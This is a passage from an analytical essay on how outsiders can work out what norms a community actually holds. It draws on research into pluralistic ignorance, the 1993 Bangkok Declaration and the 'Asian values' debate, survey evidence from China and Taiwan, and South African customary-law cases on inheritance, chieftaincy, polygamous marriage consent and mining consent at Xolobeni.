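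Kuran applied the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised nearly everyone. Many people had opposed their governments while believing that others supported them. This can last for decades and end in weeks, because people differ in how much open opposition they need to see before they join in. In a hypothetical group of ten, one person will protest alone, another will join after seeing one protester, a third after seeing two, and so on up to nine, so all ten end up protesting. If the second person had needed to see two protesters, the first would have stayed alone, even though the group's private opinions were the same.

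The Saudi men seem to have kept quiet about their views more than they lied about them. In an online survey of 703 married men in early 2020, 59% said that they and their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men who very often discussed it estimated support at 80% on average, close to the true figure of 84%, while those who very rarely discussed it estimated 44%. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that silence may leave men with false beliefs, or that men who expect disapproval may avoid the subject.

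### The same mistake in 60 countries

Gaps similar to the Saudi one turn up almost everywhere, which suggests that guardianship, religion or an authoritarian state may not be enough to explain it. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gallup poll of 66,214 people in 60 countries, conducted between September 2020 and February 2021. About half of the respondents gave their own view on whether women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and guessed how many of 100 random men and 100 random women in their country would agree.

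Most people in every country supported women's freedom to work, with an average of 91% and a low of 61% in Pakistan. People underestimated this support in every country, by 21 points on average. They underestimated men's support by more (29 points) than women's (13 points). In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80% of men supported women's freedom to work, but people believed that most men did not.

The other respondents considered whether governments and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. People underestimated support in most countries and overestimated it in 20, mainly those with more gender equality. Canadians, for example, thought that almost 70% of women favoured such a policy, when fewer than half did. An outsider who asks what "everyone here thinks" can therefore get an answer that is too progressive or too conservative.

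The 60-country data suggest two main causes of the misperception. People give too much weight to the minority view, whichever it is, and they exaggerate the difference between men and women. The first error might come from outdated impressions, news reports that give both sides equal time, or a habit of guessing towards the middle. These other possible explanations make the Saudi gap weaker evidence of fear. In the United States, support for women's freedom to work was practically unanimous, and people still underestimated it.

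The poll asked about whole countries, although people's neighbours and colleagues may matter more to them. In an experiment with about 500 people in Texas, Bursztyn and colleagues told some of them how many Americans supported priority for women. Those who learned that support among men was about 11 points higher than they had thought raised their estimates for men in Texas, and for their male colleagues, by almost 8 points. People seem to use the national figure to estimate support among those around them, which may mislead them if their town or workplace is unusual.

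*How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023, updated January 2026), a research summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports that both actual and perceived support are associated with female employment. This correlation cannot show which causes which, because seeing more women at work might change what people think and what they expect others to think.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* surveyed male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. It largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about the effects on the family. Because the students were not married men with a decision to make, the survey replicates the misperception but not the experiment. The results on the family questions also suggest that "support for women working" is too broad a description. People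 may accept a woman's right to a job but disagree, or misjudge one another, about how her job affects her children.

### Measuring norms where speech is risky

All these findings depend on people telling researchers what they really think. This is a particular concern with *Misperceived Social Norms*, where agreement may have been the safe answer because by 2018 the Saudi government was encouraging women to work and one of its funds had helped pay for the research. But a man who feared his neighbours more than the government would have had a reason to hide his support, and the Arab Barometer's 77% figure dates from years before Vision 2030.

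The researchers tested for this in their national survey with a list experiment, which lets men answer without revealing which statements they accept. A random half of the men saw three statements about the labour market and said only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with those three plus the statement about women working. If the first group agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.7, for example, the difference of 0.8 would mean that 80% agreed with the added statement. The actual estimate was also 80%, compared with 82% when men were asked directly, so there was little sign that men were hiding their opinions in the survey.

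A list doesn't fully protect respondents, because a man who agrees with all four statements or with none reveals his view of women working. The method can estimate support only for the group, and it does so less precisely than a direct question put to the same number of people. It also works only if respondents understand and trust the protection.

In other methods, researchers ask people about each other. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ones. In a method that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced in 2009, participants first say what they think a person should do, and then earn money by guessing how many others gave the same answer. The gap between the answers and the guesses can reveal pluralistic ignorance, as it did in Riyadh. But the payment depends on what others said, not on what they believed. If 90% of a village falsely tell a researcher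 that they support the headman's rule, a villager who knows they are lying still earns the money by guessing 90%.

The 60-country study checked whether people expected others to lie about their views. It asked some respondents how many others "will say that they agree" and other respondents how many "will truly agree". The answers were nearly identical, which suggests that respondents expected little lying on this topic. Where people know that everyone lies, the two answers should differ, as long as it is safe to say so.

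In Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's method, published in 2013, participants rate how socially appropriate an action is, usually on a four-point scale, and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. To match it, they have to look for an answer that everyone can expect everyone else to give, and a shared norm is an obvious candidate. Because participants don't reveal their own views, a frightened person can take part more easily, but the method cannot detect that she and most of the others privately object. In Riyadh, it might well have shown that letting one's wife work outside the home was less acceptable than 87% of the men thought it was.

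The method can also hide the norms of minorities. Charness and colleagues report studies in which Republicans and Democrats did not draw on their own party's norms unless they were reminded of their party. Members of a religious minority who wanted to win the money would also have a reason to give the majority's answer. Newer versions let participants spread tokens over several answers, which can show that they are unsure what the norm is or think people are divided. But a version in which participants first give their own moral views is hard to use on taboo subjects.

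| Method | What it can find | What happens if people are afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Private approval | They give the safe answer |
| Paid guesses about others' answers | Expected approval | They earn money by predicting others' safe answers |
| Paid matching of ratings | The publicly recognised norm | Private opposition does not appear |
| List experiment | Private approval in a group | It helps if they trust it, but extreme totals expose them |

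Using several methods is safer than relying on one. If a direct question finds 90% support for a rule and a list experiment finds 50%, many people are probably hiding their opposition, and neither an employer nor a team using surveys to set an AI system's behaviour should rely on the 90%. The close match between 82% and 80% in Saudi Arabia suggests that men answered honestly about women's work, a topic the government was willing to let people discuss. A researcher could not assume that people would be as honest about the government itself, and might not get permission to include that question in a list experiment.

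## The Bangkok Declaration and governments that speak for a culture

A government that controls what researchers may ask can still make claims about what its people value, and outsiders must decide whether to believe them. In 1993 a dispute of this kind arose over Asia as a whole. The United Nations was preparing for a world conference on human rights in Vienna that June, the first in 25 years. At its regional meeting in Bangkok, Asian governments and Asian campaigners produced separate declarations with very different accounts of how their cultures relate to human rights.

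### Two declarations from Bangkok

Representatives of 34 governments adopted the Bangkok Declaration at a meeting held from 29 March to 2 April 1993. UN records call it the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia of the World Conference* (1993). The governments included democracies such as Japan and India and authoritarian states such as China and Iraq. They reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and agreed that nothing can justify violating human rights. But they also wanted these rights to be considered while "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities", as well as differences of history, culture and religion.

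The governments did not name any right that culture should limit. They were more definite about other states, which they said should not interfere in a country's internal affairs, make aid conditional on human rights or use human rights as political pressure. They also gave each state the main responsibility for protecting rights within its borders. Each government would therefore largely decide whether the clause about particularities was harmless or excused a great deal.

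About 240 people from 110 Asian and Pacific non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had met in the same city from 24 to 28 March. Walsh (1993) reprints their declaration alongside the governments' one in *UN World Conference on Human Rights*, a report for the Australian Council for Overseas Aid. The NGOs wrote that human rights standards are "rooted in many cultures" and that cultural practices that violate them, including those that violate women's rights, "must not be tolerated". They denied that defending human rights in another country encroaches on its sovereignty.

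The NGOs took positions independent of Western governments. They condemned imperialism, accused the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank of sometimes undermining workers' living standards, and accepted that people with rights also have some responsibility to their community. They disagreed with the Asian governments mainly about who may object when a state mistreats its own people.

Walsh thought the NGOs' unanimity cast doubt on the governments' claim to represent Asian opinion. It showed that Asians disagreed with one another, but 240 campaigners could not establish what most Asians thought either. Nobody had elected them, and people who join human rights organisations are likely to value human rights more than other people do.

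The governments also disagreed among themselves, although they adopted the text by consensus. Malaysia wanted a balance between the rights of the individual and those of the community. Japan dissented from parts of the outcome because it did not regard concern about grave violations as interference and thought aid should depend on respect for human rights. Someone who read only the final text might have taken it for the settled view of the region, but not all the officials present shared it.

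### Lee Kuan Yew on order and the family

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, gave the best-known defence of the governments' position a year later. In an interview with the journalist Fareed Zakaria, published as *Culture Is Destiny* (Zakaria 1994), he told Americans not to foist their system on societies where it would not work. By "East Asians" he meant the people of Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam, and he did not claim that all Asians think alike. Time reports that he preferred the phrase "Confucian values" to "Asian values".

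Lee argued that people can enjoy their freedoms only in an orderly society. He said East Asians see the individual as part of a family, which belongs to an extended family and a wider society. Dynasties had collapsed many times in China, he said, and the family had kept people alive when no government could. He thought Americans had let individuals behave more or less as they pleased, and that the results included guns, drugs and violent crime. He also thought Western governments had taken over duties that families perform better.

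Lee's main example was a Singaporean drug law. A police or customs officer who sees someone behaving as if they have taken drugs can require a urine test, and anyone who tests positive goes straight into treatment. Lee expected Americans to call this an invasion of individual rights. But people who are afraid to go out at night because of crime have also lost some freedom, and a society can reasonably accept some intrusion to reduce that fear.

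Lee could also point to Singapore's economic success. In 1965 the country ranked economically with Chile, Argentina and Mexico, and by 1994 its income per head was four or five times theirs. But economic growth shows at most that a government's policies worked, not that people shared its values. In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) doubted that authoritarian rule had even caused the growth. He noted that Botswana, a democracy, was one of the fastest-growing countries in the world. He thought East Asia had grown through policies such as open markets, land reform and widespread schooling, none of which required a government to suppress its critics.

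The governments had another argument, which does not depend on Lee's view of the family. Outsiders had often imposed their own standards on Asia, and many Asians suspected that this was still happening. Indonesia complained at Bangkok that aid conditions assume that violations happen only in the countries that receive aid. According to The Independent, the Thai prime minister, Chuan Leekpai, told the meeting that changes in human rights practices "must emerge primarily from within". If a donor punishes a poor country for holding political prisoners but trades freely with a rich one that does the same, people in the poor country have good reason to distrust the donor's motives.

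That is a good reason for foreigners to be cautious. It gives much less support to the claim that a particular government speaks for its people, because the Asian NGOs that had met in Bangkok a few days earlier were also speaking "from within".

### Kim Dae Jung's reply

Kim Dae Jung, a South Korean opposition politician who became president in 1998, answered Lee in the same journal with *Is Culture Destiny?* (Kim, 1994). He agreed that nobody should foist an alien system on a society where it will not work. But he denied that democracy was alien to Asia and called Lee's view of Asian cultures self-serving.

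Some of Kim's evidence is historical. The Chinese philosopher Meng-tzu, or Mencius, taught almost two thousand years before John Locke that the people come first, the country second and the king third, and that people may overthrow a king who governs badly. In Korea, followers of the Tonghak religion believed that "man is heaven", which helped inspire nearly half a million peasants to revolt in 1894. China and Korea also had boards of censors to check misconduct by the emperor and his officials.

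Kim sometimes overstates his case. He claims that the Qin dynasty treated everyone fairly regardless of class, though it is better known for its harsh punishments. He also says the civil service examinations guaranteed equal opportunity, even though by his own account the candidates came from an aristocratic class of little more than a tenth of the population. But he only needs to show that criticism of rulers has Asian roots, and the example of Meng-tzu is enough to show this.

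Kim's evidence about the present is more damaging to Lee. He argued that East Asian governments would not interfere so much if they really left people's lives to their families. South Korea required every household to attend a monthly neighbourhood meeting to hear government directives, and Singapore regulated chewing gum, spitting and littering. Lee could answer that even a popular norm needs enforcing against the few who ignore it. Still, the more a government has to police a way of life, the harder it is for an outsider to tell from people's behaviour whether they have chosen it.

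Lee and Kim quoted the same Confucian maxim, which moves from cultivating oneself to ordering the family, governing the country and bringing peace to the world. Lee took it as a lesson in self-reliance, while Kim took it to emphasise the role of government and the moral duties of the ruling elite. Neither offered evidence of how most people who know the saying understand it. Zakaria's comment on the interview, that because cultures are complex "one finds in them what one wants", applies to democrats as well as to authoritarians.

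Kim's argument from consent does not depend on old texts. He asked whether democracy had ever been given a chance in places like Singapore, and argued that policies meant to protect people from social change will fail if a government imposes them without consent. He also predicted that democracy would be flourishing in Asia by the end of 2025. He was too optimistic, as the Communist Party still governs China. But the party's survival does not show that Chinese people would reject democracy, since they have had no free vote on it.

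### Sen's evidence from Asian history

Sen objected to treating Asia as a unit at all, since about 60% of the world's people live there. Even single countries are hard to describe. He quotes an almanac that counted 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among 124 million Japanese, which means at least 81 million people belonged to both groups. It would therefore be a mistake to divide Japan into separate religious communities and count what each of them accepted.

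Sen looked in ancient Asia for components of modern liberal democracy, such as valuing personal freedom and believing that everyone should have it equally. He did not claim to find liberal democracy itself there, and he did not think anyone could find it in ancient Europe either. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves. His Indian contemporary Kautilya, who advised an emperor on how to hold power, likewise protected the liberty of the upper classes while accepting slavery.

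Other Indian rulers went further. In the third century BC the emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved across his empire urging people to respect one another's sects, and he extended this tolerance to the tribal people of the forests. In 1591–92, when the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should suffer interference because of religion and that anyone could change faith. Sen acknowledges that this tolerance had limits, since the same decrees required that a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover be returned to her father by force.

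Confucius also gives authoritarians less support than they suppose. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, he answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." And when a governor praised a man who had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that among his people a father and son would cover up for each other. Lee's defenders want loyalty to the family and obedience to the state to support each other, but in this story a person has to choose between them.

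Sen's examples refute the claim that freedom and tolerance are foreign ideas in Asia, but they don't show what most Asians believed then or believe now. An emperor's edict is no better evidence of popular opinion than a minister's speech, and Ashoka may have urged tolerance because many of his subjects lacked it. Lee could accept all of Sen's examples and still maintain that most East Asians today care more about order, and only evidence about living people can settle that claim.

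Sen's separate answer to the argument about Western domination was that the people whose rights are in dispute are Asians, and the West's past wrongs cannot reduce what they may claim from their own governments. He added that human rights belong to people as human beings, so a foreigner does not need a repressive government's permission to help someone whose rights it violates. He did not conclude that foreigners should intervene everywhere, because intervention can be ineffective or harmful.

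### Reporting, deciding and protecting

When a government appeals to its people's values, it may be claiming that most people accept a norm, that the government has the authority to decide the matter, or that it is protecting a way of life, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| The government's claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Most people here accept this norm | Evidence of attitudes and conduct that others can check | A law, an election victory or a diplomat's statement |
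| We have the authority to decide | A fair process by which the people gave the government this power, and respect for its limits | A survey in which most people like the decision |
| We are protecting a shared way of life | Evidence that people share it, that something threatens it, and that the measure helps at a fair cost to those who object | The age or popularity of the custom |

Lee's law on drug testing illustrates the difference. An honest survey could show whether most Singaporeans accept the tests, but not whether parliament had the authority to permit them, which depends on the constitution and on how fair the parliamentary elections were. To show that the tests protect an orderly society, Lee would need figures on drug use before and after the law, and an account of what happens to innocent people whom officers stop.

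The Bangkok Declaration contains all three claims. The governments said it expressed "the aspirations and commitments of the Asian region", which is a report of the region's views. They asserted that all countries have the right to determine their political systems, which is a claim to authority. They also objected to "the imposition of incompatible values", which suggests they were protecting something.

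The claim to authority depends on the word "countries". If a country's people have the right to determine their political system, foreigners may not choose it for them, but it does not follow that whoever holds power may. A military government that has cancelled elections can cite this right much more convincingly against a foreign invader than against its own voters.

Even elections do not always measure what most people accept. Lee said he was not convinced that one vote for each person was best, and suggested giving two votes to men over 40 with families, though he had not found it necessary. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters have two votes each. If 30 of those 40 support a law, together with 15 of the other 60, it passes by 75 votes to 65. A government could then truthfully say that the country had decided, even though only 45 of the 100 people supported the law.

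The claim to protect a way of life does not require a majority, since a language that only a fifth of the population speaks may be well worth protecting. Lee's own language policy was fairly respectful of people's choices. He said he had let parents decide whether English or their mother tongue should come first, and that over 30 years English had won, helped by the rewards of the job market.

Lee took a different approach to public order. Landow quotes a book that describes him as willing to suspend the right to an open and fair trial for "known criminals or political agitators", on the ground that witnesses were too frightened to testify. Fear of a criminal gang might justify special protection for witnesses, but detaining political agitators also removes the people most likely to dispute the government's account of what Singaporeans value.

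### When a government is a good witness

A government can know a lot about its people through its census, schools and courts, and through officials in villages that no foreign researcher has visited. An elected government also risks losing office if it badly misjudges what voters want. An outsider would be foolish to ignore what a government or a chief says about local norms.

But its statements are useful only if they would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that most people accept a norm. If the government would claim popular support 95% of the time when it had that support, and 90% of the time when it did not, its claim should raise her estimate only to about 51%. Now suppose that a free press and an opposition party make false claims embarrassing, so that when the government lacked support, it would claim to have it only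 30% of the time. The same claim should then raise her estimate to 76%.

She can therefore learn a lot by asking what happens to people who contradict the government. The NGOs at Bangkok reported that several countries in the region had no independent media and that states jailed and even killed people for speaking out. A government that punishes dissent in this way may still be right about its people's values, but its claims about them are nearly worthless as evidence. This matters equally to an aid donor and to a company that lets a government specify a chatbot's values.

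A government's statements are more credible when they go against its interest. If a government that wants to keep a custom admits that 40% of the population opposes it, an outsider can reasonably believe that the opposition is at least that large. By contrast, the governments at Bangkok claimed to express the aspirations of a region without saying how many people shared them or who did not.

### What people tell pollsters in China and Taiwan

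Surveys offer a way to check what governments say. *Political Culture Theory and Regime Stability*, a study of politics in mainland China and Taiwan, reports that Western scholars publishing between 2001 and 2008 repeatedly found about 80% of people in China satisfied with the regime. Trust in the government was also high, yet people expressed a strong desire for democracy.

These answers do not necessarily contradict each other. A person can trust the present government and still want to be able to vote it out. She may also use "democracy" to mean a government that looks after the people, which does not require competing parties and is close to the old Chinese idea of people-based politics that Kim describes. A researcher cannot tell which she means without a follow-up question about elections or opposition parties.

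Economic growth, the usual explanation for the regime's popularity, does not fit all the evidence. Some 20 million workers lost their jobs in state-owned enterprises under reforms that began in the late 1990s, but a survey by Wenfang Tang, published in 2005, found that laid-off workers in China's rust belt supported the regime no less than other people did. *Political Culture Theory and Regime Stability* concludes that prevailing cultural norms about politics help explain such support.

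The best survey evidence for Lee comes from places where people could speak more freely. The first round of the Asian Barometer survey, carried out between 2001 and 2003, covered attitudes to democracy and its alternatives in several Asian societies. According to *Political Culture Theory and Regime Stability*, only a minority in both South Korea and Taiwan considered democracy the best form of government, while most people supported possible authoritarian alternatives. In Southern Europe, by comparison, over three-quarters thought democracy preferable under all circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 10, people in Taiwan also rated their political system as more democratic than they thought it ought to be.

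Kim was president of South Korea for most of this period, so the results fit poorly with his claim that Asians were increasingly embracing democracy. They do not establish Lee's view either. Both societies had become democracies only recently, and people may have been judging their new politicians rather than expressing a long-standing preference for order. Both also remained stable democracies, and people can think that an authoritarian government might sometimes be better without agreeing to live under one.

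Answers from mainland China are harder to interpret. As with the Saudi men, the figures could be misleading if people are hiding their views, and criticising the government is riskier than approving of women's work. The writer He Qinglian alleges that state security officials infiltrate joint surveys by Western and Chinese academics and screen the data. If she is right, even honest answers may be changed before they reach the researcher. People's willingness to say they want democracy may not show that they are answering without fear, because the Communist Party itself uses the word "democracy" approvingly.

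People may also be sincere but badly informed. If censors have removed reports of corruption, a citizen may sincerely say that she trusts the government, though she might not if she had read them. Donaldson and Dunfee could count her approval towards an authentic norm only if she and others also had a real right to object.

Comparisons between groups can be more informative than the overall level of support. If fear inflates everyone's reported support by a similar amount, Tang's finding still suggests that losing a job did not turn most workers against the regime. The finding would be less convincing if the unemployed were more afraid than others, perhaps because they depended on officials for help. Even if everyone answered honestly, the 80% figure would measure satisfaction with the government, not acceptance of its account of their culture.

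## South African courts and disputes over what custom is

Judges also hear from people who claim to speak for a culture, but unlike researchers, they must reach a decision even when the evidence is mixed. South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, subject to the constitution and any legislation specifically on customary law. A judge may therefore have to determine what a community's custom is to decide who inherits a house, who becomes chief or which of two women was a man's wife.

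Old records of custom are an unreliable guide. Colonial and apartheid governments ruled black South Africans partly through chiefs, and the versions of custom that officials wrote down tended to suit both them and some of the chiefs. Lawyers distinguish official customary law, the version in statutes, textbooks and old judgments, from living customary law, which is custom as a community now practises it.

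Official and living customary law can differ a good deal. State courts applied a rule of male primogeniture, under which a dead man's oldest male relative inherited his estate. *Customary succession and the development of customary law* argues that this distorted a looser living principle, which let the oldest male "step into the shoes of" the dead man and administer his possessions as he would have done. Under the official rule, an heir could evict his brother's widow, whom the living principle required him to house, and tell a magistrate that custom allowed it.

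### Striking down male-only inheritance

The Constitutional Court's *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004) concerned the official customary rule of primogeniture. Corruption Watch's *Bhe v Khayelitsha Magistrate* (2022) explains that this rule and the Black Administration Act of 1927 prevented two children from inheriting their late father's estate. The court struck down the rule, as it applied to property, and the provisions that enforced it. According to ESCR-Net's *Bhe v. Magistrate Khayelitsha & Ors*, the court held that the Act had "ossified" official customary law and that primogeniture discriminated unfairly against women and children born outside marriage. Until Parliament passed a new law, the ordinary statute on inheritance without a will would apply, with special arrangements for men who had several wives.

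The judges wrote that the constitution requires customary law to be accommodated, "not merely tolerated", and that a customary rule is not invalid just because it differs from a statute. They judged the rule by whether it was consistent with the constitution. Popularity therefore could not have saved primogeniture, just as majority opinion did not save India's law against homosexuality.

Justice Ngcobo, dissenting in part, wanted to develop the customary rule in line with the constitution instead of abolishing it. The legal scholar van Niekerk also criticises the abolition of a rule at the core of indigenous law, and argues that it will be a theoretical exercise that deepens the divide between living and official law. Maunatlala (2023) thinks courts and Parliament should have found an alternative to extending a general statute to customary estates.

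Van Niekerk's prediction matters most for people who never go to court. If a village carries on as before, a daughter there may gain little from a judgment in her favour. But Ngcobo's approach would not necessarily have helped her more, because a reformed customary rule also needs someone to enforce it. The living principle may have given heirs duties towards the family, but the two children in *Bhe* needed a right they could enforce against a relative who ignored those duties.

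### A council that changes the custom

Four years later the court heard a case about a community that had changed its own rule. According to Quimbee's *Shilubana and Others v. Nwamitwa*, the chief of the Valoyi in Limpopo died in 1968 without a son. Custom barred women from the position, so his brother Richard Nwamitwa succeeded him instead of his daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana. The Valoyi's traditional authorities later decided that she should become chief, but Richard's son claimed the position.

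Two lower courts ruled for the son. According to Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022), the Constitutional Court held that those courts had failed to recognise the traditional authorities' power to develop customary law, and that Shilubana was the rightful heir.

The judgment told courts to weigh past practice, present practice and the need for legal certainty. A passage in Constitutionally Speaking's *Quote of the week* explains how past practice fits in:

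- If a norm appears from tradition and nothing suggests that it has changed or is changing, past practice is enough to establish it.
- If present practice suggests a change, past practice alone is not enough.
- Past practice is also not decisive if the constitution requires the courts to develop the rule.

The judges added that a litigant need not ordinarily prove custom in court, as if it were "foreign law in its own land".

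Shilubana's appointment would probably have failed a test of majority approval and compliance, because chiefs seldom change and a single decision in favour of a woman is not yet a practice. The court avoided this problem by recognising the decision itself as a development of custom. If a community could not develop its custom in this way, it could never make the first exception to a rule about its chief.

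The ruling also changes how an outsider should understand what traditional leaders say about custom. A chief who testifies that women have never ruled is a witness, and other evidence may show that he is wrong, but a council that resolves that a woman may rule is making the custom. A judge has to work out which a leader is doing, because one who claims to be describing an old rule may really be making a new one.

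The power to develop custom belonged to the traditional authorities, so the ruling did not depend on how many of the Valoyi wanted a woman chief. Leaving that power to traditional leaders is a weakness where people dispute their right to office. The Mail & Guardian's *An urgent rethink on customary law is needed* (2013) criticises a 2003 statute for keeping existing traditional leaders in place despite deep disagreement about many of them. In a later appeal over a disputed throne, summarised by Polity, the court treated evidence of custom and past practice as essential, but considered fitness to govern and public participation relevant alongside ancestry. This approach gives ordinary members some influence, though much less than a vote would.

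### Must a husband inform, consult or obtain consent?

In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another* (2013), the Constitutional Court had to determine what the custom was from people's differing accounts of it. Nobody claimed that a council had changed the custom.

Modjadji Mayelane married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga custom in 1984. After he died in 2009, she discovered that another Tsonga woman, Mphephu Ngwenyama, claimed to have married him in 2008. The Recognition of Customary Marriages Act of 1998 allows a man to have several wives. It requires couples to marry in accordance with customary law, but does not mention the first wife's consent. The lower courts had disagreed about a different requirement, that a court approve a contract dividing the family's property. The Constitutional Court decided that the lack of such a contract did not make the second marriage void, so the marriage's validity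 depended on whether Tsonga custom required the first wife's consent.

The court's judgment, also reported as *MM v MN and Another* (2013), records the evidence the High Court received. The Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ngwenyama v Mayelane and Another* (2012) gives more detail about the brother's statement. The table also includes the experts, who gave their views only after the Constitutional Court asked for more evidence.

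| Who | What they told the courts |
|---|---|
| Mayelane | Custom requires the first wife's consent, and her husband neither told her nor asked her |
| The husband's brother | The first wife must be consulted, and the husband's blood relatives should witness the marriage |
| Ngwenyama | Mayelane was never married to him; in the High Court she did not deny Mayelane's account of the custom |
| Experts | It is customary to get the first wife's consent, or at least to inform her |

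A wife whose consent is required can prevent her husband from marrying again. If he only has to consult her, she can argue with him, and if he only has to inform her, she can at most prepare for the new marriage or leave him. The Constitutional Court treated the brother's statement as support for Mayelane, even though the appeal court's account of it mentions only consultation.

Mayelane argued that the existing evidence was enough. Ngwenyama disagreed, as did three organisations that had joined the case as friends of the court: the Women's Legal Centre Trust, the Commission for Gender Equality and the Rural Women's Movement. After the hearing, the judges ordered further evidence on Tsonga practice. The blog Now Without Hesitation (2013) reports that this evidence ranged from the views of community members to those of experts, and presents the case as an example of how hard it is to define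 a community and deal with disagreement among its members. The experts' summary in the table comes from the Mail & Guardian's *Concourt* (2013).

Six of the ten judges did not choose between the competing descriptions. They combined them into a procedure, which Dafel (2013) sets out in a commentary on the case:

1. A Tsonga man may marry again, although this is no longer the general practice.
2. He must tell his first wife that he intends to.
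3. She is expected to agree and to help with the arrangements.
4. If she refuses, people try to persuade her, and then the two families try to resolve the problem.
5. This may end in divorce.
6. If he never told her, the community does not recognise the second marriage, though its children remain legitimate.

This reconciles much of the evidence, since a witness who had only seen wives agree might well say that custom requires consent. But the six judges' description of custom does not make clear whether a husband could take another wife if his wife kept refusing and neither spouse sought a divorce.

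The six judges did not need to settle this to decide the case, because Moyana had never told Mayelane about his marriage to Ngwenyama, which made that marriage invalid. But they still developed Tsonga law to require the first wife's consent to a second marriage. They reasoned that a wife is not her husband's equal if he can bring a new partner into their home without her agreement, and that dignity includes making the important decisions about one's own life. They applied the new rule only to later marriages to avoid harming women who had already become second wives.

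The other four of the ten judges agreed that Ngwenyama's marriage was invalid, but they thought the evidence showed that Tsonga custom already required consent, so the court did not need to develop it. The customary-law expert Jan Bekker seems to have shared their view. He told TimesLIVE (*Victory for first wives' club*, 2013) that the judgment had confirmed an "ancient truth".

The minority also objected to collecting new evidence at that stage. Osman explains in *Ascertainment of Customary Law* that the Constitutional Court does not hear witnesses or cross-examination, so it could not have resolved a conflict between sworn statements. This objection is serious, but the minority would have relied on Ngwenyama's failure to dispute Mayelane's account in the High Court, which shows little about what other Tsonga people accept. Ngwenyama was trying to prove that Mayelane had never been married,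 and may have had no reason to argue about first wives' rights.

None of the judges knew how many Tsonga people thought consent was necessary. A survey could have measured this, but a test of compliance would have depended on how the few men who still take a second wife behave.

### How far the consent rule has spread

The Tsonga evidence has since affected people who are not Tsonga. On 17 June 2025 the Mpumalanga High Court (2025) ruled on a man's two marriages, celebrated under Bapedi and Swati rites. GroundUp's *Court annuls man's second marriage because his first wife did not consent* reports that the judge applied the *Mayelane* rule and held the second customary marriage invalid. He relied on constitutional rights that all women have, so he had less need to ask what Bapedi or Swati custom required.

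His ruling also went against how the mourners had behaved at the man's funeral. According to Family Laws, they had treated the second wife as chief mourner while the first wife watched from the edge, and the obituary had named the second wife as the surviving spouse. The second wife cited this to support her claim. An outsider looking only at conduct might have concluded that the community regarded her as the widow, but the mourners may not have known that the first wife had never consented.

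Husbands can also use the rule to their advantage. In a High Court case between a divorcing Pedi couple, the husband argued that the marriage had never been valid because he had not obtained his first wife's consent. Property and his pension, half of which an earlier order had frozen, were at stake. If such an argument succeeds, a man can benefit from having wronged his first wife, at the expense of a second wife who may not have known about it.

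People may also struggle to prove that they married under custom. Press Portal's *SCA's Landmark Decision Exposes Vulnerabilities OF Unregistered Customary Marriages* (2026) describes a woman who relied on a page from her identity document, issued by Venda, one of apartheid's "homelands". She had no marriage certificate or supporting witness statements. In such a dispute, even someone who relies on living custom may depend on a record made by apartheid-era officials.

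### Whose consent counts at Xolobeni?

In *Baleni and Others v Minister of Mineral Resources and Others* (2018), the North Gauteng High Court considered who could agree to a mine on behalf of a community. An Australian company wanted to extract titanium from coastal sands at Xolobeni in the Eastern Cape. Many members of the Umgungundlovu community, whose ancestors settled there in the early 1800s, opposed the mine. The government and the company argued that mining law required them only to consult the community. The court held that a 1996 statute protecting informal land rights also applied, so the minister needed the community's full and informed consent.

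The community had about 307 adults in 70 to 75 households. Of these adults, 128 (42%) brought the case, and they came from 68 households, more than 90% of the total. The other adults did not necessarily support the mine. Using only the list of applicants, a lawyer could have called the opposition nearly unanimous by counting households, but could not have shown majority opposition by counting individuals.

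The applicants rejected majority voting as the test in any case. They said that under Mpondo custom people seldom decide divisive matters by majority vote, and that even majority support for mining would not be enough, because those who stood to lose their land would also have to accept the compensation and be willing to move. This standard protects the people with the most at stake much more than majority voting does, but it also lets a few households block a project that nearly everyone else wants.

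Parliament had already put a majority rule into the 1996 statute. It deems every community's custom to include the principle that a majority of the rights-holders at a meeting can give up communal land, if they had proper notice and a fair chance to take part. Anyone who loses land in this way is entitled to compensation. If 150 of the 307 adults attended such a meeting and 76 voted for the mine, those 76 would be a majority at the meeting but only a quarter of the adults. The statute resembles the older official customary law in that legislators wrote down a rule that the community did not recognise as its own.

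The court did not fully resolve this conflict. The applicants asked it to declare that their custom required consensus, or at least substantial consensus, but the final order did not include that declaration. The judge wrote that the community must decide according to its custom, but she also quoted a Constitutional Court judgment that applied the statute's majority rule. Both sides will therefore be able to cite her judgment if the community ever has to vote.

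The chief's position made it even more important to decide whose consent counted. According to the court papers, Chief Lunga Baleni had once strongly opposed the mine but now supported it, had accepted a company vehicle and had become one of the company's directors. If these claims are right, his agreement is weak evidence of what his people wanted, and relying on it would have let the company help choose the community's spokesman.

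How the community's boundary was drawn also mattered, because Umgungundlovu belongs to the larger Amadiba community and to the Mpondo nation. The 1996 statute defines a community as a group, or a "portion of a group", whose members share rules about access to common land. This allowed the people nearest the mine to count as a separate community. If the law had required the consent of all the Amadiba, people who lived further away and might gain jobs could perhaps have outvoted those who would lose their fields.

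Even so, the court heard about the custom from only one side of the community. The government and the company did not dispute the applicants' account, but neither belonged to the community. The residents who favoured mining, who might have described the custom differently, were not parties to the case.

### Do judges find custom or make it?

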